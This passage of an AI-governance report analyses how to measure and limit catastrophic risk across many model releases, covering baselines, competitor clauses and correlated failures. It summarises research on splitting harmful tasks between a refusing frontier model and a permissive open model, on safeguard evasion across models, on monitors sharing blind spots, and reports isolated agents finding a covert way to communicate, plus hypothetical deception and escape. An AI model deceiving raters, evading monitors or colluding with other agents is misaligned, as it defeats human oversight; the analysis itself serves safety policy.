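| Update | Growth since the last release | Growth since the last full assessment | Full assessment due, counting from the last assessment? |
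|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | No |
| 2 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | No |
| 3 | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | No |
| 4 | 1.5 times | 5.1 times | Yes |
| 5 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | No |
| 6 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | No |
| 7 | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | No |
| 8 | 1.5 times | 5.1 times | Yes |

If the developer counts from the last full assessment, it carries out two more in eight months. If it counts from the last release, growth is always 1.5 times over one month, so neither condition is ever met. By the eighth update, the model's effective compute is about 26 times that of the last model the developer assessed, and after a year it is about 130 times. At each update, the developer can truthfully say that the latest change was well below the threshold.

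The six-month rule covers slower progress. With growth of 1.2 times a month, the model reaches only about three times its starting level after six months and would not reach four times until the eighth monthly update, so the rule brings the assessment forward by two months.

A developer that compares each version only with the one before it may also be unable to see the risk rising. Suppose each update raises the yearly risk by 20%. No existing method could reliably distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1.2 in 10,000. After eight updates the risk is 4.3 times the original, and a tester comparing those two versions would have a better chance of noticing the difference.

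Even with a well-chosen starting point, some updates can reach customers without a full assessment. In the example, the third update has 3.4 times the effective compute of any model the developer has fully assessed. Anthropic's policy allowed for this by requiring a margin. For a model to stay under the existing safeguards, the comprehensive assessment had to show that it was unlikely to reach a dangerous capability threshold without surprising advances in widely available methods for improving trained models. The assessors also had to forecast informally how much test results would improve before the next round of assessment.

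A measure of capability also doesn't reflect everything that changes risk. If a developer weakens a filter or opens the model to ten times as many users, effective compute stays the same. The European code is better here because its triggers include changes in tools and use, although it relies on the company to judge which changes are material. A good policy would probably combine a numerical trigger that is hard to dispute with a duty to reassess after any other change that could matter.

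### Two disputed decisions

Developers and their critics have disagreed about which releases need a fresh public assessment. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, though it presented the model as better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, at coding and following instructions. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate system card. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, told TechCrunch that the performance gains made a safety report more important. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and did not surpass the company's o3 model in intelligence.

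That is close to the "similarly safe" argument in the European code, which came out about two months later. This kind of argument is reasonable because a full report on every weaker model would take time away from the strongest ones. But OpenAI released o3 and its system card two days after GPT-4.1, so outsiders could not have checked the comparison on the day GPT-4.1 came out. Lower overall intelligence also doesn't establish that a model is similarly safe. Under the code, a company would have to compare scores in each area of risk, consider differences in safeguards, and put its reasons in a Model Report.

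Later that April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubtful ideas. In an account published on 2 May, the company wrote that it had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Automated tests and a trial with users had looked good, but the company had no specific test for flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch and to announce even subtle updates.

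OpenAI's tentative explanation is relevant to writing reassessment triggers, even though flattery is far less serious than catastrophe. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and the company thought that together they may have caused the flattery. A developer that tests each change separately can miss an effect like this, whatever baseline it uses, so it also needs to test the version that customers will get.

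### The case for counting by model

Although it is hard to decide what counts as one model, the best reason to limit the risk from each model, rather than only the total, is that someone can stop a release. The developer can delay, add safeguards or give up before a release, but has no later chance once a model's weights are published. Nobody decides the industry's total risk, which results from many separate decisions by companies that may not know each other's plans. A regulator who learned that the total was too high would still have to choose a particular model and tell its developer to hold it back.

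Existing rules already rely on decisions about individual models, so decision-makers can act promptly on a risk figure for one model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises the European code's requirement that companies base "go/no-go decisions" about developing, releasing and using a model on whether its risks are acceptable. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was far enough below the capability thresholds. If they chose to deploy it, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before deploying it.

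The evidence is also about individual models. Samwald and colleagues want evaluators to have the version with the fewest safeguards, access to the model's internal workings where appropriate, and enough time, which they put at 20 working days or more for most risks and methods. Evaluators can't run tests like these on "the industry's models in 2027" as a group. An estimate of the total risk therefore has to combine estimates for single models with assumptions about how their risks overlap, and those assumptions may be weaker than anything in the tests. Someone who distrusts per-model estimates has little reason to trust a total built from them.

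A limit per model also makes responsibility clearer, because each developer answers for what it releases. The code asks each company to name the people who manage the risks from its models and, after a serious incident, to identify the model involved and analyse the root cause. Under a limit on the industry's total risk, one careless company could use up most of the allowance, and a careful one would have to hold back its model because of a product it had not built and could not test.

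A running total that only ever goes up can increase risk. Suppose a developer has used up its risk allowance for the year by October, and then finishes a model that is safer than the one its customers are using. The developer can't release the replacement, so the riskier model stays in service. A more careful total would subtract the risk removed by withdrawing the old model, but someone would have to estimate that reduction as well.

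A per-model assessment can account for scale, which critics might say it ignores. Samwald and colleagues list the number of users and the model's interactions with other AI systems among the sources of risk that a company should consider for each model. A harder objection is that 25 models can each be well within a limit and still carry too much risk together, as in the invented industry. A defender of per-model accounting can accept this and answer that the regulator should set a lower limit for each model, which still leaves every decision with someone who can make it.

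The argument is weaker when changes reach users or the company's own staff without a release decision. A developer can give an old model new tools, loosen a filter, or hand an unreleased model to thousands of employees, and may not consider any of these a release. Per-model accounting works only if someone in the company has the authority to stop these changes too, and a current estimate of the model's risk to guide that decision.

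## Choosing the baseline from which an increase is measured

Developers often judge a new model by its marginal risk, which they can measure from several baselines. If the baseline includes everything already on the market, it rises with each release. Each release in a long series can then stay within a limit on marginal risk while the total risk climbs far above that limit.

Suppose a regulator lets each release add at most 0.05 percentage points to the annual chance of a major biological attack, which stands at 1.0% before the first release. Developers then release 25 models, and all of them pass because each adds only 0.02 points to the level just before its release. Together they raise the annual chance to 1.5%, an increase of 0.5 points, which is ten times the limit for a single release.

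The general result takes one line. If R₀ is the risk at the start and Rₙ is the risk after n releases, then

Rₙ − R₀ = (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁)

because every term in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If no bracket may exceed c, the total increase can't exceed n × c, but nothing limits n.

This sum doesn't require the models' risks to be independent, because each bracket is the difference that one release made, given everything released before it. It does assume that each assessment starts from exactly the level of risk at which the previous one ended. If a developer gives an old model new tools without assessing the change, the extra risk becomes part of the next release's baseline, and no developer is held accountable for it. The true total is then larger than the sum of the reported increases.

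Allowing no increase would prevent the growth, because if every increase is zero or negative, so is the total. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that European transport regulation has a principle of this kind, under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The principle works best when a new system replaces an old one, since adding a second railway line as safe as the first still leads to more accidents.

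### The baselines in use

Williams and colleagues list several possible baselines for an AI model: human performance on the same tasks, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. The next table extends the invented example to show how much the choice matters. The new model is the 25th release, and the 2023 models are the first two. In the last row, a competitor has also released a model with weak safeguards.

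| Baseline | Annual risk in the baseline | Annual risk with the new model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 1.00% | 1.50% | 0.50 points |
| AI models of 2023 | 1.04% | 1.50% | 0.46 points |
| Today's market, with the developer's previous model still on sale | 1.48% | 1.50% | 0.02 points |
| Today's market plus the competitor's model | 1.60% | 1.61% | 0.01 points |

The new model looks safest in the last row, where the world is most dangerous.

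Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by including only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that these did not consistently specify which baseline was used. A reader told that a model brings "no significant increase in risk" may therefore not know whether the figure behind that claim resembles the 0.50 or the 0.02. Chen and Alaga warn that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make every model look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

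A fixed-date baseline is also ambiguous, because it can mean the world as it was on that date or today's world with only the AI that existed then. Suppose cheaper laboratory equipment has raised the risk of an attack by 0.3 points since 2023, regardless of AI. A developer would be responsible for that rise if the baseline were the world of 2023, but not if it were today's world with only 2023's models.

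The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July uses a baseline of the second kind in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use it for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote to "otherwise" gives the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. The threshold for known weapons, which refers to significant help for people with basic technical training, has no such date.

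Comparisons like this get harder to test each year because a trial needs a control group that works without newer AI, and ordinary search engines now use newer AI to answer many questions.

### Risk creep

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, uses the term "risk creep" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) for increases in risk that compound across several models, though each is too small to cross a threshold for new risk. The Forum adds that an irresponsible company could shift the baseline for everyone else by releasing a risky model.

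The Forum also sees problems with a standard that companies fix permanently at a date such as 2023. Companies that keep to it could fall behind if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and may be unable to sustain it without industry-wide or international standards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, although a baseline of today's world with 2023's models largely addresses that objection.

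The Frontier Model Forum left the choice of baseline open. As one approach, it suggested that developers keep their standards at least as strict as those of the current ecosystem, and share enough about their safeguards to make that possible. This would stop any one company from falling below its peers, though all of them could still weaken their standards together.

### Comparing a model with its competitors

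When a baseline includes competitors' models, other companies' decisions can raise it. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred to measuring against such a baseline, some only implicitly. Microsoft considered how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weights models. Amazon considered whether a model gives material help beyond publicly available research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models. Google DeepMind wrote in February that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but kept a provision for adjusting security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

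Meta classed a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, this test could clear two equally dangerous models at once, because if either were enough for an attack, the attack could still happen without the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

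They compare this reasoning to a worker who has been employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable. If developers measure each release against a baseline that includes only earlier releases, the increases add up to the total increase in risk. They can add up to less if every company includes all the others' models in its baseline, and in the asbestos case they add up to zero.

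Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained their reasons in any detail. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, because the extra risk attributable to Anthropic would be small. Anthropic would then also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

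OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, has a similar clause. OpenAI's reason is that a competitor's poorly protected model could raise the baseline risk and limit how far OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. OpenAI could then adjust the safeguards it requires for that type of capability, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has such a system and lacks comparable safeguards.
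- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

The final condition means that OpenAI can't undercut the competitor's standards, so a race to lower standards should stop just above those of the least careful developer. It could start again whenever a less careful developer appeared. The condition about overall risk applies to each adjustment separately, so a series of adjustments could pass even if their combined effect was large.

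Under OpenAI's framework, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The clause's conditions about public acknowledgement and stronger safeguards don't apply to that decision.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these comparisons reliably. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections before it had determined for certain whether the model needed them, and a company knows much less about a competitor's model than about its own. Published test results may not be comparable, and competitors may keep some safeguards secret. Commercial pressure could also lead a company to overrate its own safeguards or underrate a competitor's.

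Even with perfect information, standards could erode. One company might abandon a safeguard and prompt many others to do the same at once. Or companies might each make small reductions that seem justified individually, without anyone noticing how much the total risk had grown. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety requirements because a competitor had caused more deaths. They report no case of an AI company lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses, so the erosion they describe is still a prediction.

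### The latest versions

Anthropic has dropped both the 2025 clause on lowering safeguards and the underlying commitment, made in its earlier policies, to reduce its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels regardless of what competitors did. The 2026 policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

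Anthropic still assesses absolute risk. If it finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and partly relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its Risk Report must cover four further subjects:

- how its models' capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected the assessment
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation

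It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. This promise doesn't limit the absolute risk, but outsiders would at least know that the company was relying on the increase being small even though the total was large.

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own risks are relatively low, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Competitors' models may well be unavoidable from one company's point of view, but each competitor can make the same argument about Anthropic's models. If they all do, every company treats a risk that they are creating together as unavoidable.

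Comparisons with competitors can also make Anthropic's standards stricter. If Anthropic clearly leads in developing models that can automate AI research, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such models can make that argument, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall risk reduction. These promises depend on strong evidence about other companies, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack.

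In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI considered it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

OpenAI's competitor clause appears to still be in force. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. This document keeps OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools for known biological and chemical threats, and its rules for accepting risk contain no competitor clause. But in the accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. In August the company promised to develop that framework further (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026), and in September it applied the framework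 in classifying its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, to decide whether a model needs safeguards against helping novices with biological weapons. When it decides how strong those safeguards should be, it can use a moving baseline that takes competitors' models into account. The fixed baseline ensures that the model still counts as dangerous when competitors release similar ones, but it doesn't prevent OpenAI from weakening the safeguards.

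### Smaller steps at the same pace

A developer can reduce the marginal risk of each release without slowing its progress by releasing more often. Suppose its progress raises the annual risk by 0.5 points over a year, and the limit is the same 0.05 points per release. Four equal releases would each add 0.125 points and exceed the limit, but ten would each add 0.05 and comply. In general, if risk grows by g over a year and each release may add at most c, the developer needs at least g/c equal releases to comply.

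The risk at the end of the year is the same in each case. If anything, frequent releases expose the public to each new capability sooner.

An increase in the number of developers can have a similar effect. If ten companies each release one model a month, and each model adds 0.05 points, all of them comply while the total rises by 0.5 points every month. A limit on the rate of increase would address this if it applied to all the developers together.

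Risk can build up over many small updates even when developers aren't trying to game the limit, since many of them update their models frequently anyway. Small steps also have advantages, because a problem may come to light before the next release makes it worse, and defenders have more time to adapt. But someone has to be willing to stop when the evidence shows too much risk, and a developer that compares each version only with the last may never see that evidence.

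### The case for marginal risk

Williams and colleagues criticise competitor baselines but consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. One advantage is that it is easier to measure than absolute risk. Researchers can give one group of novices a model and another only a search engine, then compare how far each group gets with a laboratory task. Two experts might disagree about whether the annual chance of an attack is 0.1% or 2%, and still agree that a model adds little to that chance if it made no difference in a good trial.

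Marginal risk also shows how much a developer's decision would change the total risk. The developer of the 25th model can avoid 0.02 percentage points of annual risk by holding it back, but cannot reduce most of the other 1.48 points. Holding it back also has a downside if the model would have helped people develop vaccines or repair insecure software.

Comparisons with competitors' models are most persuasive when the danger is theft. A thief gains little by stealing weights that are no more capable than those anyone can download, so there is little reason to protect them at great expense. Williams and colleagues think the European Code of Practice appears to allow this comparison when a company decides how well to secure a model against theft. They find it less clear whether a company may use competitors' models to justify weaker safeguards against other dangers, such as misuse.

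The size of the marginal risk depends on who is making the decision. The developer of the 25th model is deciding whether to add 0.02 points of risk. A regulator who writes a rule that lets all 25 models through is deciding whether to allow 0.5 points, as is an industry body that recommends a baseline to all its members. A developer's marginal figure can therefore be correct and still be the wrong one for judging the rule.

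### Fixed, moving and absolute limits

The original example, with 25 releases that each add 0.02 points to a starting risk of 1.0%, gives very different results under different limits.

| Limit | First release to fail |
|---|---|
| Each release may add up to 0.05 points to the current risk | None |
| The total increase since the start may be up to 0.05 points | 3rd |
| The total increase since the start may be up to 0.3 points | 16th |
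| The annual risk may be up to 1.2% | 11th |

A limit of 0.05 points allows every release when the baseline moves, but blocks the third when the baseline is fixed. A regulator who switches to a fixed baseline therefore has to reconsider the limit as well.

An absolute limit on risk has no baseline, so nobody can weaken it by choosing a convenient one. But the risk can exceed the limit for reasons developers don't control. If cheaper laboratory equipment raised the risk from 1.0% to 1.3% before the first release, a limit of 1.2% would forbid every model, including harmless ones. One solution is to count only incidents to which a model materially contributes, as California's SB 53 does. Even then, an attack could count if the attacker used a model but would have succeeded without it.

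Even with a fixed baseline, total risk can grow if testers assess one model at a time. A new model can usually do whatever its predecessors could, so comparing it with 2023 tools should capture the progress made over many versions, but not the number of such models. If 25 companies each offer a model that adds 0.04 percentage points to the 2023 baseline, every model is within a limit of 0.05 points, but together they could add a full percentage point if their risks add up.

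Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which kind of baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A developer could follow the advice about baselines by reporting two figures for each release. The increase over the current market shows how much the release decision changes the risk, and the increase over a fixed baseline shows how much the risk has changed from that baseline.

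Developers will eventually want to update a fixed baseline, because it gets harder to establish what people could do with the tools of 2021 or 2023. In the example, replacing the models of 2023 with those on the market just before the 25th release would cut the reported increase from 0.46 points to 0.02, although no model had become safer. Statisticians handle a similar problem when they change the base year of a price index by linking the new series to the old one. A developer could likewise publish the 0.44 points accumulated under the old baseline and keep counting them towards the limit.

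## Combining the risks of several models

Adding up the risk estimates for each of a developer's models is often a good way to estimate their combined risk. But the sum is too high if the same attackers could have used any of the models, and too low if the models are more dangerous when used together.

Suppose each of two models has a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe this year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

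P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

where the last term is the chance that both do. If the two models fail independently, that term is 0.01% and the total is 1.99%. If they always fail together, the total is 1%, and if they never do, it is 2%. The total therefore always lies between the larger figure and the sum, as long as both figures still hold when both models are in use. Estimates from testing each model alone may not meet that condition.

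### Accidents that grow with use

Adding up the risks of several models works best for accidents, because more use gives a model more chances to make a harmful mistake. Williams and colleagues give as examples bad health advice and chatbots that worsen users' mental health. If a competitor's chatbot already harms people in these ways, a company that weakens its own safeguards exposes more people to harm without making the competitor's users any safer. Most such accidents are far too small to count as catastrophes, but the same reasoning applies to large ones. If ten electricity grids each rely on a different unreliable model, there are ten chances of a major blackout.

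Williams and colleagues reason similarly about losing control of a model. They write that if one risky model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, two could double the probability.

Assessing each model separately can leave their combined risk unknown. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) examines whether a model might sabotage an organisation that relies on it. The analysis focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, and concludes that the other models pose "similar or less risk". Five models that each pose a risk similar to that of Opus 4.6 could together pose almost five times its risk. The actual multiple is probably smaller, since many of the other models are much less capable or have fewer opportunities to do harm.

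### Attackers who can choose a model

Misuse is different because an attacker can choose between models. Suppose three models would give a terrorist group a 1%, 0.6% and 0.5% chance of building a biological weapon. If the group picks the most helpful model and makes one attempt, its chance is 1%, not the sum, 2.1%. The same problem came up with the yearly cyberattack estimates of Murray and colleagues, where adding two companies' figures would count the same attackers twice.

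The relevant figure is for the most dangerous model the group can obtain, taking its safeguards into account. This may not be the most capable model. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic examined both Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model with enhanced protections, and Claude Sonnet 4, its most capable model with only basic ones.

If attackers always chose the most dangerous model, a company could lower its safeguards to a competitor's level without increasing the risk of misuse. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for this to be true of two equally capable models:

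- **Awareness.** Attackers have to know that the competitor's model would help them. They may not, especially if nobody has published its dangerous capabilities, and may instead use a better-known model.
- **Low switching costs.** Attackers have to be able to change models easily. They usually can, but moving from a hosted model to an open one may take computing power and technical skill.
- **No complementary strengths.** Using both models must give attackers no advantage over using one.

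Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

An invented example shows how much attackers' awareness of models can matter. Of 100 attackers, 40 know about an obscure model that gives each of them a 1% chance of success. The other 60 use a famous model whose safeguards limit each attacker's chance to 0.1%. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.46. If the famous model's developer weakens its safeguards to the obscure model's level, the expected number more than doubles to 1, even though the most dangerous model on the market is no more dangerous than before.

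Easy switching also has a drawback when every model has safeguards, because an attacker who fails to get past one developer's safeguards can try the next. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of getting past the safeguards on each of five models, the chance of getting past at least one is 41%. Using the largest single-model figure as the combined risk would give 10%. An assessor therefore needs to know whether attackers pick one model or try them all.

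### Models that are more dangerous together

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) ran an early experiment on combining models with complementary strengths in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They paired frontier models of the time, which refused harmful requests, with less capable open models that rarely refused. An attacker could give the difficult but harmless parts of a task to the frontier model and the harmful parts to the weaker one.

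The largest experiment used 300 test cases in which the task was to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. The researchers also tested each model alone, both on the whole task at once and on the task divided into steps, to check whether any improvement came from using two models and not just from dividing up the work. The table shows the better of each model's two solo results beside the result for the pair.

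| Open model | Open model alone | Claude 3 Opus alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 0% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 0% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 0% | 31% |

Every pair in the table did better than the sum of its members' results. In a separate test of 130 hacking tasks, Mixtral alone succeeded at 11%, Claude 3 Opus alone at 2%, and the two together at 22%. But on the flawed-code task, Mixtral did no better with Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, than it did alone.

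Like other test scores, these percentages aren't probabilities of a catastrophe. Jones and colleagues used another AI model, GPT-4, to judge the results, because hiring security experts to check 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. They also didn't try very hard to get past the frontier models' refusals, and an attacker who knew how to do that might have needed only one model.

The experiment still shows a serious gap in testing models one at a time. The strong model contributed without producing anything harmful, so teaching it to refuse harmful requests more reliably wouldn't have prevented the misuse. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers test models in combination and keep reassessing them after release, because each new model creates new combinations. Testing every pair would be a lot of work, since 25 models form 300 pairs and a twenty-sixth adds 25 more. A tester would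 have to start with the most likely pairs, such as the developer's strongest model and the best open model.

Later papers address the same problem. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) introduces a test that assumes attackers also have weaker models. It also introduces a defence that tracks requests across separate conversations, though attackers could often still evade it. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) also builds on the argument that safety shouldn't be measured one model at a time.

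AI systems can also become more dangerous together even if no attacker combines them. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that interactions between systems can create risks that are hard to predict by studying each system alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Williams and colleagues imagine a worse case, in which several models escape their developers' control and exchange code and strategies.

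Interactions also make it hard to say how much risk each model adds. Suppose models A and B each carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe alone, but the risk from having both is 0.5%. Whichever model is released first has a marginal risk of 0.1 percentage points, and the other has a marginal risk of 0.4. This attributes all the risk from the interaction to the developer that releases second, even though the interaction requires both models.

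### Models that fail together

Assuming that models fail independently can be badly wrong if they share a weakness. For instance, if several developers use a training method that rewards a model for seeming honest to human raters, all their models might learn to deceive people in situations the raters never see. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards might also work on models with similar safety training.

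There is good evidence that language models make similar ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a second dataset with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. This is worrying for frontier models, which are the most accurate. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

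Forecasting errors show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The suggested causes are overlapping public internet training data and similar architecture and training on human feedback. Using models from several companies therefore doesn't guarantee much diversity. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that standard training often doesn't produce diverse models without deliberate intervention.

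*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can agree simply because some questions are hard. Part of the similarity may therefore have nothing to do with shared training. Suppose two models each get 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones right, and the test has equal numbers of both. Each gets half the questions right overall, so if we ignored difficulty and treated their errors as independent, we would expect both to be right or both wrong on 50% of the questions. The actual figure is 82%, even if their errors are independent within each group.

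*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimated how differently 38 models produce text by measuring how well a compression program could shorten pairs of their responses. After adjustment for how often other models chose the same wrong answers, pairs that differed more tended to share fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, although the effect was modest. Groups of five models chosen for their differences also gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups.

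The total risk is the same whether models fail together because of their training or because they face the same difficult conditions. The cause matters for prevention, however, since training models differently won't help if a new kind of attack would defeat them all anyway. It is also unclear how far these findings apply to catastrophes, which are much rarer than wrong answers on a test.

The next table shows how much the combined risk could change if the models' failures are dependent. Each model again has a 1% risk. In the middle column, half of that risk comes from a flaw that would make every model fail, and the rest is independent.

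| Models | Independent failures | Half the risk shared | All fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.99% | 1.50% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.4% | 1% |
| 25 | 22.2% | 12.3% | 1% |

The last column has the lowest probability of any failure, but a failure there would be the most severe. With 25 models, the expected number that fail is 0.25 in every column. If they all fail together, there is a 1% chance that hospitals, banks and governments lose all 25 at once, compared with practically zero if they fail independently. A limit on the probability of any failure would therefore favour identical models, while a limit on the probability of a very large failure might favour diverse ones.

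Shared failures are especially dangerous when one model checks another. If a model misbehaves with probability 1% and a second model misses the misbehaviour 1% of the time, the chance of an uncaught failure is 1 in 10,000, provided the two failures are independent. If the second model instead misses every case in which the first misbehaves, the chance is 1 in 100, a hundred times what a company would estimate by assuming independence.

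### Adding to a risk that is already high

When the risk is already very high, another developer can add little to it. Suppose each developer in a race has an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such AI has a 90% chance of doing so and a 10% chance of being safe, in which case it prevents later ones from doing harm.

With two developers, there is a 96% chance that at least one succeeds in building such an AI, so the risk of extinction is 90% of 96%, or 86.4%. With three, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 99.2%, and the risk of extinction rises to 89.28%. The first developer adds 72 percentage points to the risk of extinction, the second adds 14.4, and the third adds 2.88.

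Any of the three developers could truthfully argue that if it alone left the race, the risk would fall by only 2.88 points. But if all three left, the risk would fall by 89.28 points, about ten times the sum of those individual reductions. An agreement between developers could therefore reduce the risk far more than their marginal figures suggest.

The example assumes that a third competitor doesn't make the others less careful. If the extra competition cut the chance of a safe outcome from 10% to 5%, the risk with three developers would be 94.2%, and the third would have added almost eight percentage points. Saturation also doesn't excuse a developer whose model carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, because small independent risks barely overlap.

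### Users who move to a new model

Adding the figures for an old model and its replacement can count the same use twice. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.03% for an old model with 100 million users and 0.02% for its replacement with the same number. The sum of 0.05% would be correct if each model had its own 100 million users all year.

If the same people use the old model for 30% of the year and the new one for the other 70%, the total risk is 0.3 × 0.03% + 0.7 × 0.02%, or 0.023%. But the new model may attract people who didn't use the old one. If it adds 50 million users for that 70% of the year, the total rises to 0.03%. This is the same risk as keeping the old model in service all year, even though the new one is a third safer for the same amount of use.

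This adjustment is suitable only for risks that move with users from one model to the next. Stored weights are still worth stealing after users have switched to a newer model, and an attacker may keep using the old model because its safeguards are weaker. An old model's lifetime risk estimate may also need correcting. If the developer assumed four years of heavy use and most users leave after two, the remaining accident risk is lower than estimated, but the risk already incurred in the first two years still counts.

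### What uneventful years show

Experience with earlier models can lower a risk estimate. If each model-year (one model in use for one year) carried an independent 3% risk, the chance of 100 uneventful model-years would be less than 5%, so a record that long is fairly strong evidence against a risk that high.

The record is much weaker evidence about small risks. Similar evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 uneventful model-years, which is 1,200 years with 25 models in use. Models that share weaknesses provide even less evidence, because a year without trouble from 25 nearly identical models may amount to a single test.

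An assessor can combine a record with earlier beliefs using Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to explanations that made the observations likely. Suppose the assessor initially thinks a developer's models are equally likely to carry a risk of 2% or 0.01% per model-year, which averages about 1%. After 100 independent, uneventful model-years, the probability of the higher figure falls from 50% to about 12%, and the average risk falls to about 0.25%.

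Then the developer finishes a more capable model. If the assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the old record is irrelevant to the new model, the estimate for that model goes back up to about 0.6%. And if the old models were too weak to cause a catastrophe even if they had tried, the original 1% may itself be too low, because the assessor chose it with weaker models in mind.

Engineers face the same problem with self-driving cars. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that test drives support a reliability claim only for the software version that was tested. It adds that data from earlier versions is probably unusable for machine-learning components, because nobody can explain well enough how those components work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes newer statistical methods that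 can use evidence from before a change, under assumptions about whether the change was an improvement. For a more capable AI model, those assumptions are often disputed.

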